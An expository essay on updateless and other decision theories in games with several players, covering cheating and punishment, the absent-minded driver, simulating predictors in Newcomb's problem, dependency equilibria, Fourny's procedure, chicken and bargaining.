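An agent can choose each act as it comes, using everything it has learned by then, or it can choose a policy ex ante, before any information has arrived, and then carry it out. The two methods lead to the same conduct if the agent forgets nothing and deals only with chance events. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* explains that such an agent can solve its last decision first and work backwards, updating its probabilities in the usual way. The methods can lead to different conduct if the agent forgets things, or if someone else responds to the policy before the agent has carried it out.

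### Punishing a cheater

In 2009, Wei Dai and others discussed time inconsistency on LessWrong. An agent is time-inconsistent if it makes a plan and then prefers not to follow it when the time comes. Dai thought UDT solved every case involving a single agent, but said games with several players were still an open problem. The economist Robin Hanson found this odd, since the ordinary time inconsistencies in game theory all involve several players. A simple example is a game in which A decides whether to cheat B for some gain, and B, if cheated, decides whether to punish A, which would also hurt B. Before the game, B would like to commit to punishing A, but would prefer not to do it once A has cheated.

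Here is the game with numbers added. A's payoff comes first.

| | B punishes cheating | B lets cheating pass |
|---|---|---|
| A doesn't cheat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A cheats | −2, −4 | 2, −3 |

The game has two Nash equilibria in which neither player randomises. In one, A is honest because B would punish cheating. Cheating would lower A's payoff from 0 to −2, and B loses nothing by planning to punish because B never has to do it. In the other, A cheats and B lets it pass. Being honest would lower A's payoff by 2, and punishing would lower B's by 1.

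Subgame perfection removes the honest equilibrium. Once A has cheated, B gets −4 by punishing and −3 by not punishing, so punishing isn't B's best response. A can work this out, so A cheats.

Dai blamed the inconsistency on B's updating, meaning that B treats A's cheating as a fixed fact. Suppose it is common knowledge that A can simulate B or predict B accurately. B should then reason that deciding to punish makes it more likely that A foresaw punishment, and so less likely that A cheated. Ex ante, a policy of punishing cheating is worth 0 to B, and letting it pass is worth −3. A UDT agent in B's position would therefore punish cheating. A foresees this and stays honest, which restores the equilibrium that subgame perfection removed.

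A policy of punishing can be better for B even if the forecast is imperfect. Suppose A always cheats a B who would let it pass, and has a probability e of cheating a B who would punish. The policy of punishing then has an expected payoff of −4e, which is better than the −3 from letting it pass if e is below ¾. But B should now expect to carry out the punishment sometimes, and each time it will get −4 instead of the −3 it would have got by letting it pass.

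A TDT agent may act differently. According to one participant, B punishes because it believes A's choice depends on B's, and a TDT agent that has been cheated learns that this belief was wrong, so it may no longer have a reason to punish. A UDT agent doesn't update, so it still punishes. The same participant then began to doubt that a UDT agent would punish. If B was certain that A would respond to its policy, B's beliefs imply that A can't have cheated, and it isn't clear how a UDT agent should reason about something it considers logically impossible.

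### Cheating regardless, and reputation

Dai himself raised a more serious problem. A could reason the way B does and adopt a policy of cheating no matter what it predicts B will do. If B can foresee this, B would lose 1 by punishing A and would not deter it, so B doesn't punish and A gets 2. Dai concluded that UDT removes the time inconsistency only by turning a sequential game into a simultaneous one, which has more equilibria.

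Another participant replied that game theorists make this conversion all the time. The table above is an example. Both outcomes were Nash equilibria from the start, and subgame perfection was the only reason to discard one. Dai accepted the correction. He wrote that he should have said that subgame perfection no longer seems reasonable under UDT, and that it is unclear what could replace it for narrowing down the solutions.

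A classical game theorist would say that Dai has changed what A knows. In the usual version, A sees what B does but not how B decides. B may threaten to punish cheating, but if such threats worked, someone with no intention of carrying them out would make them too. A therefore learns nothing from the threat. This argument applies equally to two deterministic programs, provided that each sees only the other's acts and not its code, so it doesn't depend on B having free will.

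If A has seen police reports about B's earlier victims, the classical reply is that the model should include those earlier encounters. Suppose B meets a series of potential cheats, all of whom know its record, and each meeting is followed by another with probability d. Nobody cheats B as long as it has punished every cheat so far, but if it ever lets one go, everyone afterwards cheats and B gets −3 each time. By letting a cheat go, B gains 1 now but loses 3d/(1 − d) later on average. B should therefore punish if d is at least ¼, and punishing is then part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The argument fails if everyone knows which meeting is the last. B won't punish in that meeting because there are no later cheats to deter, which removes its reason to punish in the meeting before, and so on back to the first.

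The classical reply deals with reputation, but a predictor could read B's policy in their only meeting, when B has no record to protect. A game theorist can model that case too, by having B fix its policy first and letting A see it. Punishing is then subgame-perfect, for the same reason that Column would commit to being fair in McClennen's game. Dai and the game theorist agree about what B should do if it commits first. They disagree only if A predicts B's conduct but B is still free to reconsider once cheated. *On Functional Decision Theory* would call a B who punishes at that stage irrational, but better off for being known to be irrational.

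Parfit's hitchhiker has much the same structure. You are stranded in a desert, and a driver who can predict your choices will take you to town only if he expects you to pay him when you get there. In the version in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, staying in the desert is worth 0, rescue is worth 10 and paying costs 1. The policy of paying is therefore worth 9 and the policy of refusing 0. Once you are in town, though, refusing is worth 10 and paying 9. If the driver is a player, "rescue" and "pay" are not even a Nash equilibrium, as with Column's fairness in McClennen's game, so the conflict with game theory doesn't depend on subgame perfection.

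### The absent-minded driver

A forgetful agent's policy and acts can conflict even when nobody else is involved. According to *The Absent-Minded Driver Problem Redux* (2017), the game theorist Harold Kuhn introduced the problem of rational choice with imperfect recall, and Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein analysed the following example as a one-person game. A man is driving along a road with two exits. His payoff is 0 if he takes the first exit, 4 if he takes the second, and 1 if he drives past both. The exits look alike, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

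His policy can only be a probability p of driving on, the same at both exits. He takes the second exit with probability p(1 − p) and passes both with probability p², so the policy is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Driving on for certain is worth 1, and turning off for certain is worth 0.

The driver has to randomise afresh at each exit, which game theorists call a behavioural strategy. In a mixed strategy, a player picks a complete plan at random before the game starts. Kuhn proved that the two are equivalent for players with perfect recall, but the driver lacks it. He has only two complete plans, "always drive on" and "always turn off", and no mixture of them gives an average payoff above 1.

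The trouble starts when he reaches an exit and thinks again. With p = 2/3, he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so he might give probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 to being at the first. Suppose he now picks a new p, to apply here and at any later exit. It is worth 4p − 3p² if he is at the first exit and 4 − 3p if he is at the second. On average, that is

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²,

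which is highest at p = 1/3. He always knew that he would reach an exit, so he has learned nothing surprising, yet the policy that looked best at home no longer does.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in 1997 that this calculation lets the driver choose too much. At any exit, he controls only what he does there, and must take his behaviour at the other exit as given. If he is at the first exit, turning off pays 0. Driving on takes him to the second, where he will drive on with probability 2/3, so it is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. If he is at the second, turning off pays 4 and driving on pays 1. Overall,

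- driving on is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5;
- turning off is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon his policy.

This calculation is causal because the driver treats himself at the other exit as a different player whose strategy is fixed. p = 2/3 is an equilibrium between the two players. The driver's probabilities come from a rule called generalised thirding, which weights each position by how often the agent can expect to be in it. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that, with these probabilities, the best ex ante policy always passes the causal test.

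In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues also consider an equilibrium concept that combines EDT with another rule, generalised double halving. Every trip includes at least one exit, so a driver who uses this rule doesn't change his probabilities for complete trips when he reaches one. Because he follows EDT, he also treats his choice at this exit as evidence about his choice at the other. He therefore values p at 4p − 3p², as he did at home. CDT and EDT can both support the ex ante policy, but each requires different beliefs about where the driver is.

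If the driver could tell the exits apart, he would get 4, three times as much. In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues call the gain from perfect recall the "value of recall" and find that it can be unbounded. They mention testing AI agents as one application of imperfect-recall games. A tester can wipe an agent's memory and run it again, and the agent may not be able to tell the runs apart.

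### A predictor that runs a simulation

Newcomb's problem puts the agent in a similar situation if the predictor works by running an exact simulation of the agent. The agent decides once in the simulation and once in front of the real boxes, and can't tell which decision it is making. Game theorists say that positions a player can't tell apart, like these two, belong to the same information set.

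Parfit's hitchhiker then becomes the absent-minded driver with different payoffs. Refusing to pay in the simulation leaves you in the desert with 0. Paying in the simulation but refusing in town gives you 10, and paying both times gives you 9. If you pay with probability p each time, your expected payoff is 10p(1 − p) + 9p² = 10p − p². This rises until p = 1, so the best policy is to always pay.

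In Newcomb's problem, the best ex ante policy is to take one box, which yields $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, explain how a CDT agent can reach the same answer. Suppose it gives even odds to being the simulation. If it is, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in box B. If it isn't, taking one box costs $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by

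½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

One-boxing is better if the probability of being the simulation is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, which is far below even odds. But the agent has to care about the real agent's winnings. A simulated agent that cared only about itself would have no reason to one-box, because it will never open the box.

Cooper and colleagues also consider a predictor that is right 75% of the time. It tosses a coin. On heads it decides at random whether to fill the box, and on tails it simulates the agent. One-boxing is worth $750,000 ex ante and two-boxing $251,000. The agent's probability of being the simulation is 1/3 by the thirding rule, or 1/4 if the agent first gives each side of the coin a probability of one half. A CDT agent one-boxes in both cases.

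The causal test can also approve bad policies. In one example from Cooper and colleagues, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. The twin has to decide twice, forgetting the first occasion before the second, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Her choices are related to Dorothea's as if, on each occasion, she simulated Dorothea three times and did what the majority did with probability 5/6. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea thinks she is real with probability 1/7. Three policies pass the test:

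| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Expected payoff ex ante |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last policy is the best of all possible policies, and the middle one is the worst. CDT permits an agent with these beliefs to follow the best policy but doesn't require it to.

Other predictors can't be replaced by simulations. Cooper and colleagues' methods require the forecast to vary continuously with the agent's odds of one-boxing, so they don't cover a predictor that fills the box only if the agent is certain to one-box. Even a tiny chance of two-boxing makes that predictor's forecast jump. For some problems with such jumps, no reasonable beliefs about being a simulation make CDT agree with the best ex ante policy.

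### Which predictors simulate?

An agent needs some reason to think it might be a simulation. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that only a nearly perfect predictor provides one. To be right 99.99% of the time about people who think carefully, a predictor would have to follow their thoughts in detail, because a choice might depend on whether a memory comes to mind or a pencil breaks. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that anything working the same way as a conscious mind is itself conscious. The simulated person would then have experiences just like the real one's, and neither could tell which she was. He therefore thinks that CDT recommends taking one box against such a predictor, as he suggested earlier in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*.

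Such predictors may be impossible. Neal notes that quantum physics forbids copying a person's exact physical state without disturbing it. He also finds that randomising may be the best policy if the predictor runs several somewhat unreliable simulations. The gain from randomising can be tiny. Suppose the predictor runs three perfect simulations, the agent randomises independently in each, and the predictor follows the majority. The best policy is then to take both boxes about once in 6,000 times, which earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box.

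A less accurate predictor can use statistics instead. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and perhaps in how they approach Newcomb's problem. A predictor with access to church membership lists or library records might be right 80% of the time. An EDT agent would take one box, expecting $800,000 rather than the $201,000 she would expect from taking both. Neal's CDT agent takes both boxes, because a predictor that relies on records gives her no reason to think she might be a simulation it is running.

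Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent could identify with a predictor's forecast even if the predictor hasn't simulated anything, as long as the forecast is sure to match the agent's choice. A causal decision theorist has little reason to accept this unless some part of the predictor carries out the agent's reasoning. So self-locating doubt reconciles causal decision theory with one-boxing when the predictor simulates the agent, but probably not when it forecasts the choice without simulation, as a pollster would.

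Choosing a policy ex ante doesn't settle whether to one-box against a statistical predictor either, because "ex ante" can mean two things. Cooper and colleagues use an evidential standard, valuing a policy by what an agent can expect conditional on having it. An agent could instead choose a policy for its causal effects, but if the predictor relies on the agent's DNA at birth, an agent that chooses this way at any later time will still choose to take both boxes. A CDT agent that chooses policies rather than acts will therefore one-box only if it chooses early enough to influence the prediction.

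### UDT as a one-player game

*Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (cousin_it, 2014) proposes that UDT amounts to optimal play in a one-player game with chance events and imperfect recall. The solution is the behavioural strategy with the highest expected payoff. This gives UDT's answers to the absent-minded driver and, if the game tree includes the predictor's simulation as another move by the agent, to counterfactual mugging. The method does not require the probability that the driver is at the first exit, because it evaluates complete trips.

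An example in a comment under *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* shows why an agent should choose a whole policy and not just an output for the information it has received. Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, and an experimenter tells each of them which of two buttons to press. If both obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100, and otherwise they get nothing. An agent using the first version of UDT considers what would happen if every copy of it that was told "press button 1" pressed it. That doesn't determine the payoff if the other player was told to press button 2. An agent using a revised version, UDT 1.1, compares complete rules, which game theorists call strategies, and finds that "press the button you are told to press" is best.

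The claim seems right for the problems it covers. Once two people agree on the tree, they can calculate the optimal strategy without UDT. But as a commenter under the 2014 post observed, the diagram gives no reason to draw it one way rather than another. A two-boxer would draw the forecast in Newcomb's problem as a chance event with a fixed probability. Someone who draws it as the agent's own decision has already accepted the main idea behind UDT, that the agent should choose as if it controlled every computation that matches its own.

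Another commenter questioned the use of behavioural strategies. Suppose someone copies you, puts both copies in identical rooms, and pays them only if they choose different letters. The copies win half the time if they can toss their own coins, but always lose if they are deterministic programs with identical inputs. The game tree doesn't specify which case applies, and the commenter considered that an empirical question.

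Some problems don't fit into a tree. In one variant of counterfactual mugging, the predictor uses a digit of π instead of a coin toss. The agent could calculate the digit, and one of the two branches would then describe a mathematical contradiction. cousin_it thinks paying is probably still right but admits the model isn't detailed enough to show this. UDT was meant to cover uncertainty about mathematics as well as about events, so one-player game theory captures only part of it.

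The model also extends to several players with the same payoffs. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* points out that a combination of strategies that maximizes their expected payoff is also a Nash equilibrium. Nobody can gain by departing from it, so each player can follow UDT without proving anything about how the others think. This doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, where the players value the outcomes differently. In the discussion, the post's author predicts that "game theory will never be reduced to decision theory".

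Game theorists have studied forgetful players with conflicting interests. Piccione and Rubinstein's approach treats a player's decisions at different moments as belonging to different selves. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extend this approach to games with several players. They define four kinds of equilibrium and prove that every finite game has at least one of each. "Choose the best policy" is a complete instruction only when there is one player, because in a game with several, each player's best policy depends on the policies of the others.

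### Races to commit first

Abram Demski, who works on the foundations of decision theory, argues in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that UDT itself breaks down when there are several players. It does very well against opponents that simply respond to it. Suppose the other driver in the earlier game of chicken knows the UDT agent's policy and plays a best response. The UDT agent gets 2 if its policy is to give way, because the other driver then drives on, and 7 if its policy is to drive on, because the other driver then gives way. It therefore chooses to drive on.

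Two UDT agents can't both do this, because they can't both commit first. If each adopts the policy of driving on because it expects the other to respond by giving way, they crash.

The same thing can happen between A and B. Suppose B can't tell which potential cheats would cheat regardless, but thinks that fewer than three quarters of them would. B's best policy is then to punish. Suppose also that A thinks a fraction t of its potential victims, less than half, would punish regardless, and that the rest would foresee A's policy and not punish. Cheating regardless is then worth −2t + 2(1 − t) = 2 − 4t to A, which is more than the 0 it gets from honesty. Both have chosen the best policy given their priors, but A gets −2 and B gets −4, the worst result for each.

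An agent can try to avoid this by committing before its opponent does, but the opponent can try the same. Demski calls the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision". The earlier an agent commits, the less time it has had to learn and think. It also has to choose a policy that covers every situation it might meet, which is harder than choosing a single act.

Demski traces the difficulty to the prior. We can reasonably assume that one agent's earlier and later selves share a prior, so they can coordinate by following the policy that looks best according to it. Different agents may not share one. Their beliefs usually come to agree because they learn from the same world, but a UDT agent fixes its policy before taking that evidence into account. Most explanations of how players reach an equilibrium also rely on learning, from real or imagined repetitions of the game, and even then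 the players may settle on a bad equilibrium.

Some commenters tried to repair the theory. One proposed a UDT program for chicken that gives way unless it can prove that its opponent will. Another asked what a human should do against this program if it had enough computing power to simulate the human's decisions. This commenter wouldn't give way, because the program would foresee this and give way itself. The human then gets 7 and the program gets 2, even though the program is much better at prediction. To avoid being exploited, the program might have to not update even on what it has proved about its opponent, and nobody knows how to build an agent that does this in general.

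Another commenter doubted that there is any best way to play games with several players, since a strategy's success depends on who else is playing. Demski still thinks agents should avoid updating on ordinary facts, such as how a coin landed. He no longer thinks it makes sense for them to avoid updating on the results of their own reasoning, though he is uncomfortable treating the two kinds of uncertainty so differently.

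## Players whose choices are correlated

In a race to commit, each agent hopes the other will foresee its policy and respond to it. But two players' choices can also be linked because the players reason the same way, even if neither observes or predicts the other.

### Playing against a copy

The usual example is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself, who is in another room with the same decision to make. Suppose these are the payoffs, with yours first:

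| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| You defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

As with Soares's tokens, a CDT agent defects, although exact copies get 2 each by cooperating and only 1 each by defecting.

An EDT agent can also cooperate with an inexact copy. Let a be the probability that the copy cooperates given that you do, and b the probability that it cooperates given that you defect. Cooperating is then worth 2a and defecting 1 + 2b, so an EDT agent cooperates if a − b is more than one half. If the copy makes the same choice as you 90% of the time, whichever choice that is, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2. At 75%, both are worth 1.5.

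Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, applied this kind of argument to rational players in general and called it superrationality. If reasoning determines an answer to the dilemma, every ideal reasoner will reach that answer, so either they all cooperate or they all defect. They would all do better by cooperating, so he concluded that ideal reasoners will cooperate. His essays partly inspired TDT and UDT.

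Game theorists object that players who think alike can still defect. Suppose Ann concludes that cooperating is the only rational choice, and that Bob, who is just as rational, will conclude the same. She can still defect and get 3 instead of 2. A superrational player would answer that if this last step is sound, Bob will take it too, and they will both get 1. The game theorist can agree and say that this is what rational players get. Even if there is only one rational choice, it could be defection. Hofstadter shows that everybody would be better off if cooperation were the rational choice, but this doesn't show that it is.

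Others object that Hofstadter's players aren't in a prisoner's dilemma. If they can't choose differently from each other, two of the four outcomes are impossible and they are choosing between payoffs of 2 and 1. That may be right about exact copies, but if players match only 90% of the time, all four outcomes can happen and cooperators still do better on average. The remaining objection is the one causal decision theorists make about Twin, that evidence about another person's choice is no reason to act.

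### Dependency equilibrium

Mutual cooperation in this game is neither a Nash equilibrium nor a correlated equilibrium. In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, Spohn proposes a solution concept that allows it. He had defended two-boxing for more than twenty years, but the repeated prisoner's dilemma troubled him. If the players know which round is the last, reasoning backwards from it leads them to defect in every round. Spohn considers this result an "outright refutation" of the theory of rationality that implies it. He decided that the mistake must lie in the analysis of a single round.

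As before, let p(j, k) be the probability that the first player chooses j and the second chooses k, and let u(j, k) be the first player's payoff. Each solution concept compares an act j that the first player might choose with every alternative q:

- Nash equilibrium: Σ p(k) · u(j, k) ≥ Σ p(k) · u(q, k)
- Correlated equilibrium: Σ p(k | j) · u(j, k) ≥ Σ p(k | j) · u(q, k)
- Dependency equilibrium: Σ p(k | j) · u(j, k) ≥ Σ p(k | q) · u(q, k)

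The second player has to pass a matching test. In the tests for Nash and correlated equilibrium, the probabilities of the second player's acts are the same on both sides of the comparison, so the first player considers switching from j to q while the other player's behaviour stays fixed. In a dependency equilibrium, both players compare their acts as EDT does, judging each act by what the other player is likely to do given that act.

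For example, suppose both players cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and each defects alone with probability 1/8. A player who cooperates expects the other to cooperate with probability 3/4, so cooperating is worth 1.5. If she defects, that probability falls to 1/4, and defecting is worth 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 1 = 1.5. The two acts are worth the same, so this is a dependency equilibrium. It isn't a correlated equilibrium, because a player who has decided to cooperate would expect 3/4 × 3 + 1/4 × 1 = 2.5 from switching to defection.

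If both players are certain to cooperate, defection has probability zero, and the probability of the other player's act given defection is undefined. Spohn avoids this by starting from distributions that give every combination of acts a positive probability, then taking the limit as the unwanted combinations become rarer. Suppose both players defect with probability 0.01, each defects alone with probability 0.0001, and they otherwise both cooperate. Given that one player defects, the other defects with probability of about 0.99, so defecting is worth about 1.02. Cooperating is worth almost 2. As defection becomes rarer, and lone defection becomes rarer relative to mutual defection, these values approach 1 and 2, so mutual cooperation qualifies.

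Spohn proves more generally that any combination of definite choices is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium. The players can believe that if either departed from the combination, the other would turn out to be playing their part in the Nash equilibrium, so departing would bring at most the Nash payoff.

But nothing in the definition gives them a reason to believe this. If rare defections were independent, a defector would nearly always find the other player cooperating and get almost 3. Spohn requires only that the comparison favor the equilibrium choices under some sequence of distributions. The concept is therefore so permissive that it allows an equilibrium in matching pennies in which the first player wins every time, because the second player believes that the first will match whatever she shows.

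### Spohn's causal account

Dependency equilibria also seem to require a causal loop, since Ann's choice would depend on Bob's and Bob's on Ann's. Spohn tries to avoid this by separating decisions from acts. In the usual causal graph for a decision problem, no arrows lead into the agent's act. Spohn adds a "decision node" that represents the situation as the agent sees it, and therefore what the agent decides to do. An arrow runs from this node to the act, and the node can also affect other things.

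He illustrates the idea with the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A neuroscientist offers you $1,000 if a brain scan at midnight shows that you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you sick for three hours. You get the money for the intention, whether or not you drink. By noon you will either have the money or not, so you will have no reason to drink. Since you know this now, it seems you can't form the intention.

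Spohn thinks you can. On his account, your decision today causes both the result of the scan and the drinking. Deciding to drink brings $1,000 and three hours of sickness, and we may suppose you prefer both to neither. If you plan to reconsider at noon, you haven't really decided, and the scan will show this. Similarly, Spohn thinks that in Newcomb's problem you can regard yourself as having decided to take one box long before you saw the boxes, early enough for the predictor to have noticed.

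In the prisoner's dilemma, Spohn draws a double arrow between the players' decisions but no arrow between their acts. He imagines that each decision takes some time to form, so each can influence the other without a loop. Ann and Bob should then settle on the dependency equilibrium that is best for both, which is mutual cooperation.

But prisoners in separate cells can't influence each other's decisions. Spohn admits that one can describe the dilemma without the double arrow, and that defection is then the only rational choice. He replies that the players should see their decisions as entangled, even if they can't communicate, because each can expect the most that way. This is hard to accept, because whether the prisoners influence each other is a question of fact. Ann can't make it true that they do by noticing that she would benefit from believing it.

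Spohn's account also does not obviously help copies of a program cooperate. The shared program causes both copies' decisions, but Spohn argues that when the forecast and the decision in Newcomb's problem merely share a cause, an agent who knows its own decision situation should take both boxes, because its act then tells it nothing more about the forecast. By the same reasoning, copies that have never interacted should defect. Spohn's account works best for a decision that someone can detect before responding to it, as in the toxin puzzle.

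### Games that aren't symmetric

A more basic limitation of superrationality is that it applies only when the players are in the same position, because Hofstadter's argument compares outcomes in which everyone does the same thing. In a 2010 LessWrong discussion, a critic asked whether two TDT agents would defect if one player's payoffs changed slightly. A defender of TDT replied that the agents would still cooperate, and would ignore any change too small to alter what a CDT agent would do. The critic found it bizarre to decide whether TDT agents cooperate by checking whether CDT agents still defect, and suspected that the defender was making up the rules as they went along.

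Fourny's *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) gives a definite rule that extends superrationality to asymmetric games. The rule is the simultaneous-move counterpart of his equilibrium for games in which players move in turn. He assumes that the players would be rational and would predict each other correctly whatever happened, that they don't randomise, and that they are never indifferent between two outcomes. His procedure removes every outcome that gives a player less than they could guarantee themselves, then repeats this with the outcomes that are left.

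Here is one of his games, with the strategies renamed:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Middle | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

Bottom is best for Row whatever Column does, and Column's best response to Bottom is Right. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore Bottom and Right, which gives Row 5 and Column 6, although both would prefer the 6 and 8 they would get from Top and Left.

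Row can guarantee 5 by playing Bottom, and Column can guarantee 3 by playing Right. If rational players foresaw an outcome that gave one of them less than this, that player would switch, so the outcome would not occur. This leaves only (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6). Row can now guarantee 6 by playing Top, because Top and Left is the only remaining outcome in which Row plays Top, while Bottom could still lead to 5. Column can guarantee 8 by playing Left. Only (6, 8) gives both players this much, so it is Fourny's equilibrium.

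When Row considers Top in the second round, Row assumes that Column would respond with Left. A Nash player would hold Column's choice fixed and see that switching from Top to Bottom raises Row's payoff from 6 to 7. Only Row has to resist switching, because Left is already Column's best response to Top. Row is like the hitchhiker who has reached town and still has to pay.

The procedure leads to cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma, however lopsided. Suppose Bob would get 100 instead of 3 by defecting alone:

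| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 100 |
| Ann defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player can guarantee 1 by defecting, which rules out the two outcomes in which only one defects. In the remaining outcomes, cooperating leads to 2 and defecting to 1, so both cooperate. Bob's 100 makes no difference because the procedure uses only each player's ranking of the outcomes.

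Yet the players could do much better by agreeing on a lottery in which Ann defects alone with probability 0.9 and Bob defects alone with probability 0.1. Ann would then get 2.7 on average and Bob would get 10. Fourny proves that no other single outcome is better for one player without being worse for another, but this result doesn't extend to lotteries. *The true prisoner's dilemma with skewed payoff matrix*, a LessWrong post, also considers an asymmetric dilemma, against an alien whose algorithm the player knows only partly. The goal is to find a method that does well across the algorithms the alien might be using, which is harder than playing against a perfect predictor.

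Fourny defends his strong assumptions by saying that the players need only believe them. Someone who sincerely believes that others can read them is less likely to betray people, whether or not anyone can. But a false belief can lower a player's payoff. If Column plays Left because it expects Top, and Row plays Bottom, Column gets 0 when it could have had 6 by playing Right.

### A game of chicken

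The critic in the 2010 discussion also asked what TDT does in chicken. The payoffs were 0 each if both drivers give way and −10 each if they crash. If only one gives way, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 2.

| | Other gives way | Other drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Give way | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Drive on | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

TDT's defender said that two agents who know they use the same decision procedure will make the same choice, so both give way. The critic claimed that CDT does better than TDT here, because the game has a Nash equilibrium in which the drivers randomise and each does better than if both always gave way.

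The claim is false for these payoffs. If the other driver drives on with probability d, giving way is worth −d and driving on is worth 2(1 − d) − 10d = 2 − 12d. The two are equal when d = 2/11, so in the mixed equilibrium each driver drives on with probability 2/11 and expects −2/11. If both always gave way, each would do better, getting 0.

The critic was right, though, that always giving way isn't the best that copies can do. If each copy can randomise privately, and both use the same probability d of driving on, each expects

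d(1 − d) × 2 − d(1 − d) × 1 − 10d² = d − 11d².

If both players drive on with probability d, each player's expected payoff is highest at d = 1/22, where it equals 1/44. These odds aren't a Nash equilibrium, because against a driver who drives on one time in 22, driving on is worth about 1.45 and giving way about −0.05. A player will keep to these odds only if they think that changing their own odds would change the other player's too.

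The drivers do far better if a coin toss decides who gives way, since each then expects ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = ½.

| How the drivers choose | Probability that each drives on | Expected payoff for each |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 2/11 | −2/11 |
| Both always give way | 0 | 0 |
| Best odds for copies that randomise privately | 1/22 | 1/44 |
| A coin toss decides who gives way | 1/2 | 1/2 |

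The coin toss is a correlated equilibrium, so a driver who loses has no reason to drive on if the other is going to. But the drivers need to see the same coin and be able to tell their roles apart. Exact copies with identical information would both take heads to mean "drive on". One participant suggested using the digits of π as a public source of randomness, and another asked how players who can't communicate would agree on which digit to use.

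Spohn's and Fourny's concepts don't determine what the drivers should do either. Both drivers giving way is a dependency equilibrium, because it is better for both than the mixed Nash equilibrium. The two outcomes in which only one driver gives way are also dependency equilibria, because they are Nash equilibria. None of these three is better than another for both drivers, so they can't decide simply by choosing the best dependency equilibrium. Spohn acknowledges that the prisoner's dilemma is unusually simple in having one best equilibrium, and that selecting an equilibrium is difficult in most games.

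Fourny's procedure eliminates every outcome of this game. A driver can guarantee −1 by giving way, so the crash is eliminated first. Driving on then seems to guarantee 2, because the only remaining outcome in which a driver drives on is the one where the other gives way. No outcome gives both drivers 2, so none survives. Fourny proves that his equilibrium is unique when it exists, and says that some games have none.

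### Players who don't think alike

cousin_it complained that many discussions on LessWrong seemed to rest on a hope that better decision theory would give games with several players a single right answer. One of the examples was dividing a cake by majority vote. Suppose three people start with a third each. Two of them can vote to take half each and leave the other with nothing. The excluded person can then offer one of them 60% and keep 40%, and those two form a new majority. Every division has some majority that would prefer a different one, and reasoning more carefully doesn't change that.

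When asked to explain, cousin_it agreed that UDT and TDT don't remove the problem of strategic behaviour, but thought many people hoped a more advanced theory would.

The problem also arises when people mostly want the same thing. *Most Prisoner’s Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, another LessWrong post, describes Alice and Bob choosing between two pubs without consulting each other. If they meet at the first, Alice gets 20 and Bob gets 10. If they meet at the second, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets 20. If they miss each other, neither gets more than 2. Both meetings are Nash equilibria, and each is the best possible outcome for one of them. According to the post, they may not reach any equilibrium in a single game, because they don't know which one to choose.

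DiGiovanni (2023) makes this distinction central in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. In what he calls a collective action problem, such as the prisoner's dilemma, the players agree on an outcome and need a way to reach it, such as by making conditional commitments or reading each other's code. In a bargaining problem, such as chicken, they disagree about which outcome to aim for. He thinks greater ability will probably help AI systems solve collective action problems, but sees no guarantee that it will help with bargaining, where the difficulty comes from the other players.

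A popular proposal is to make a fair demand and to refuse unfair ones with a probability that rises with how unfair they are. Suppose two players are dividing $100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. You ask for $50. If the other player insists on $70, you accept with probability 0.7. They then expect 0.7 × $70 = $49, which is less than the $50 they would have received by asking for half. But if they fixed their demand without considering your policy, you get 0.7 × $30 = $21 on average, and three times in ten you both get nothing.

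The policy therefore works if the other player responds to it or has independently adopted the same one. DiGiovanni doubts that we can count on either. The other player may refuse to let your policy influence their demand, just as you refuse to let theirs influence yours, to avoid being exploited. Even if both players accept the same decision theory, they may model the situation differently, notice different evidence or use different approximations. The best bargaining method depends on whom you bargain with, so players with different histories may have learned different methods. Such players can't assume, as copies can, that a greedy demand will meet an equally greedy one.

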